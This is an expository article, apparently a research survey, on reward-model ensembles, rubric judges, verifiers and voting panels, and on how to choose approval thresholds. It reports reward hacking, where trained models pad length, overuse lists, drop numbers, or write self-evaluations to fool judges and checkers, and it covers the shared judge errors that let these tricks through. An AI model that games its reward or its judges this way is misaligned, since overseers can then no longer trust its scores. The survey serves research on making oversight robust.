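Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 100 and scores the rest correctly. It is 99% accurate on a random sample of answers. But if a program uses it to pick the best of 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the program will then usually pick an overrated one.

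Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known formula for the ideal result of training with a drift penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ before and after training, $R(a)$ is its score, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by $\delta$ points, training multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of $e^{\delta/\tau}$, which grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

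For example, suppose all of a model's answers to a question are equally good, but one in 1,000 contains a phrase that a reward model overrates by one point. The table shows how common the phrase becomes after training.

| Penalty $\tau$ | One reward model, with the flaw | Average of three, one with the flaw | Minimum of three, one with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
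| 0.1 | 96% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 44% | 0.1% |

Averaging three reward models cuts the error to a third of a point, which delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. Using their minimum score does prevent it. But if all three models have the flaw, neither rule helps, and the results are the same as in the first column.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of reward models, $n$, grows, training on their average score approaches the result of training on their expected score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The expected score reflects people's true preferences if the models' errors cancel out on average, but it retains any bias the models share.

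### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the rules by treating one reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard and using it to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed between them. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, all three rules (average, minimum and average minus variance) improved the final true score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, averaging still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small drift penalty. With a single reward model, the drift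 penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop over-optimisation, which made the final model much worse.

When the language model trained on the reward models' average score with flipped labels, the variance between their scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Training on the average had therefore moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models rated highly.

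Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a model, and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then used five more seeds to turn each into five reward models. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracy on ordinary test pairs differed by only about a point. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

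Five reward models worked better together than one alone, and better still when each had a separate starting model. On a summarisation task, the answers picked by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a starting model and 90% when they did not. Differences between the rules for combining scores were small, but the average was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse than the others overall.

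However, ensembles did not stop training from exploiting flaws that all the members shared:

- When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the human data to about 50%.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few details contains few errors.

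The members all gave these answers high scores, so there was no disagreement for a variance penalty to act on. Part of the difference from Coste and colleagues' results probably comes from the labels. If a reward model serves as the true standard, its bias toward lists or length counts as correct.

### From reward models to rubrics and verifiers

Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers that each give a score, which performed about as well as three separate models. The output layers share the rest of the model, so their scores probably have more flaws in common than those of separately trained models. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is still to measure the variance between members of an ensemble.

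Many developers now use a general language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets the first two, the reward is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A judge's score can contain bias as well as random error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into three parts:

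$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias might be a preference for long answers, flattery, or statements that the answer is correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to fool the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The choice of judge made a substantial difference to the final scores, and training on a plain average of the judges' scores did no better than training with the best single judge. Their method, RaRE, gives more weight to confident judges and ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. It did better than training with any single judge on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and on GPQA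 Diamond.

In the earlier example, a variance penalty would teach the model to avoid answers like B, while RaRE would leave B out of the training step, so the model would learn nothing from it. Leaving out a disputed answer is safer than penalising it when the dissenting judge may be wrong, but it wastes the answer if that judge is right.

A program can often check answers in maths and code, but it can make mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs to such a checker removed the same number of errors but led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. One reason is that all the training questions change the same model. Each time a trick fools the checker, the model becomes more likely to use it on other questions, but if the trick works on only a few, training on the rest tends to suppress it. The number of errors in a checker is therefore a poor guide to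 the harm they will do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also distinguishes random errors, which some researchers consider tolerable, from systematic errors, whose effect an error rate doesn't predict.

Testing before training isn't enough, so the practical answer is to keep testing during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the current model answers a separate set of questions every 20 training steps. Two judges grade the answers, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores, or a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, is a sign of reward hacking. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and comparing the scores won't reveal flaws that both judges share.

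### Choosing the judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, popularised panels of small judges when most evaluations relied on GPT-4 alone. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, from three different companies. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and Verga and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

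| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. It also reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own answers, since each judge had only one vote in three. But most of its lead over GPT-4 came from the quality of the small judges, as Haiku alone did nearly as well. GPT-4 seems to have relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer, and telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The results are a good reason to test small judges, but they don't show that a panel is better than its best judge.

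Judges also favour models similar to themselves, so removing a model from the panel that grades it doesn't remove all favouritism. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would predict. On two-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

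Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A likely reason is that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

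Similarity between models also matters when one is trained on the other's labels. In 12 pairs of a weaker teacher and a stronger student, Goel and colleagues found that the student improved more when the two were less alike, probably because a less similar teacher's labels contain more information that the student lacks.

Adding more judges helps little, as the study of nine judges worth two effective votes suggested. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two effective votes. It also compared the judges' votes with how a hundred people had split on each item. On three datasets, the 32 judges predicted the split about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than four people.

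Changing a panel's members can improve it somewhat. In panels of five and seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with lower-ranked ones made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied, on a scale based on human annotators, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The top judges had been voting alike. Those removed ranked in the top six, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

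A designer without labelled answers can find some shared errors by asking the judges about a claim and its opposite. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have made an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such double acceptances as a lower bound on how often two judges accept the same false claim. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both judges accept the false claim in 10, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then shows that they share an error in at least 6% of pairs, although the real rate is 10%. It misses judges that are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so a low result is not evidence that the judges are reliable.

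### How many votes to require

A panel that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of mistake, which are rarely equally serious. Accepting faulty code may break a product, while rejecting good code only means a second attempt. The designer can therefore require any number of approvals, from one to all, instead of a majority.

Suppose five judges vote independently, and each approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The panel checks 1,000 good and 1,000 bad answers, and each good answer it rejects costs $1. The last four columns show how the total cost changes with the cost of each bad answer it accepts.

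| Approvals required | Bad accepted | Good rejected | $0.10 | $1 | $5 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832 | 0 | $84 | $832 | $4,160 | $16,639 |
| 2 | 472 | 7 | **$54** | $479 | $2,366 | $9,442 |
| 3 | 163 | 58 | $74 | **$221** | $873 | $3,320 |
| 4 | 31 | 263 | $266 | $294 | **$417** | $878 |
| 5 | 2 | 672 | $673 | $675 | $684 | **$721** |

A majority vote is the best choice only in the $1 column. If accepting a bad answer costs $5, a majority vote costs twice as much as requiring four approvals.

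The best threshold depends on the answers that get exactly $k$ approvals, because only those go from accepted to rejected when the requirement rises from $k$ to $k+1$. In the example, 205 good answers and 132 bad ones get exactly three approvals, so accepting them is worthwhile if a bad answer costs less than 205/132, or $1.55. For answers with exactly four approvals, the limit is about $14.40. Three approvals are therefore enough if a bad answer costs less than $1.55, four are best between $1.55 and $14.40, and above that all five judges should have to approve.

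Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give the general rule. It depends on the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{number of bad answers}}{\text{number of good answers}} \times \frac{\text{cost of accepting a bad one}}{\text{cost of rejecting a good one}}$$

With $n$ independent judges that each approve good answers with probability $p_G$ and bad ones with probability $p_B$, the best threshold is the smallest $k$ for which

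$$\left(\frac{p_G}{p_B}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_G}{1-p_B}\right)^{n-k} \ge \kappa$$

or $n$ if no smaller number satisfies this. The share of bad answers matters as much as the costs. If accepting a bad answer costs $20 but there are nine good answers for every bad one, κ is 2.2, so the panel should require four approvals instead of five.

### How shared errors move the threshold

Real judges tend to approve the same bad answers. Suppose 20% of the bad answers are convincing, and each judge approves these 90% of the time and the other bad answers 15% of the time. The judges still approve 30% of bad answers on average, but a unanimous panel now accepts 118 of the 1,000 bad answers instead of 2. If accepting a bad answer costs $5, the total cost is $1,156 when three approvals are required and $1,190 when four are required. The best threshold therefore drops from four to three, because requiring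 a fourth approval still rejects many good answers but no longer stops many bad ones.

The mistake in the threshold costs only $34 here. The forecast is off by much more, because a designer who assumed independent errors would have expected a cost of $417.

Li and Hai's experiment shows the same pattern. They asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to approve or reject claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct verdicts were all known. They used half of the items to estimate how the models vote and the other half to measure the losses of committees of three to nine members, with κ between 0.25 and 4.

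| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Allowing for unequal costs accounted for 82% of the improvement. Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only a further 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The correlations mattered more for forecasting the loss, where predictions that included them explained 97% of the variation in the measured losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. Choosing the threshold cut the loss by only 2% for committees of three samples from one model, because the samples nearly always voted the same way.

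Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. In the example with convincing bad answers, 410 good answers and 67 bad ones get exactly four approvals, a ratio of about 6 to 1, while 328 good answers and 118 bad ones get five, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. Li and Hai prove that this can happen when the judges' votes are more strongly correlated on bad answers than on good ones. If accepting a bad answer costs $5, a person should check the answers with five approvals before those with four.

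Training a model against the same panel makes the problem worse because convincing bad answers become more common. If convincing answers rose from 20% to 80% of the bad answers, a panel that required unanimity would accept 47% of all bad answers, up from 12%. A threshold chosen before training would be out of date, and choosing a new one would require labelled answers from the trained model.
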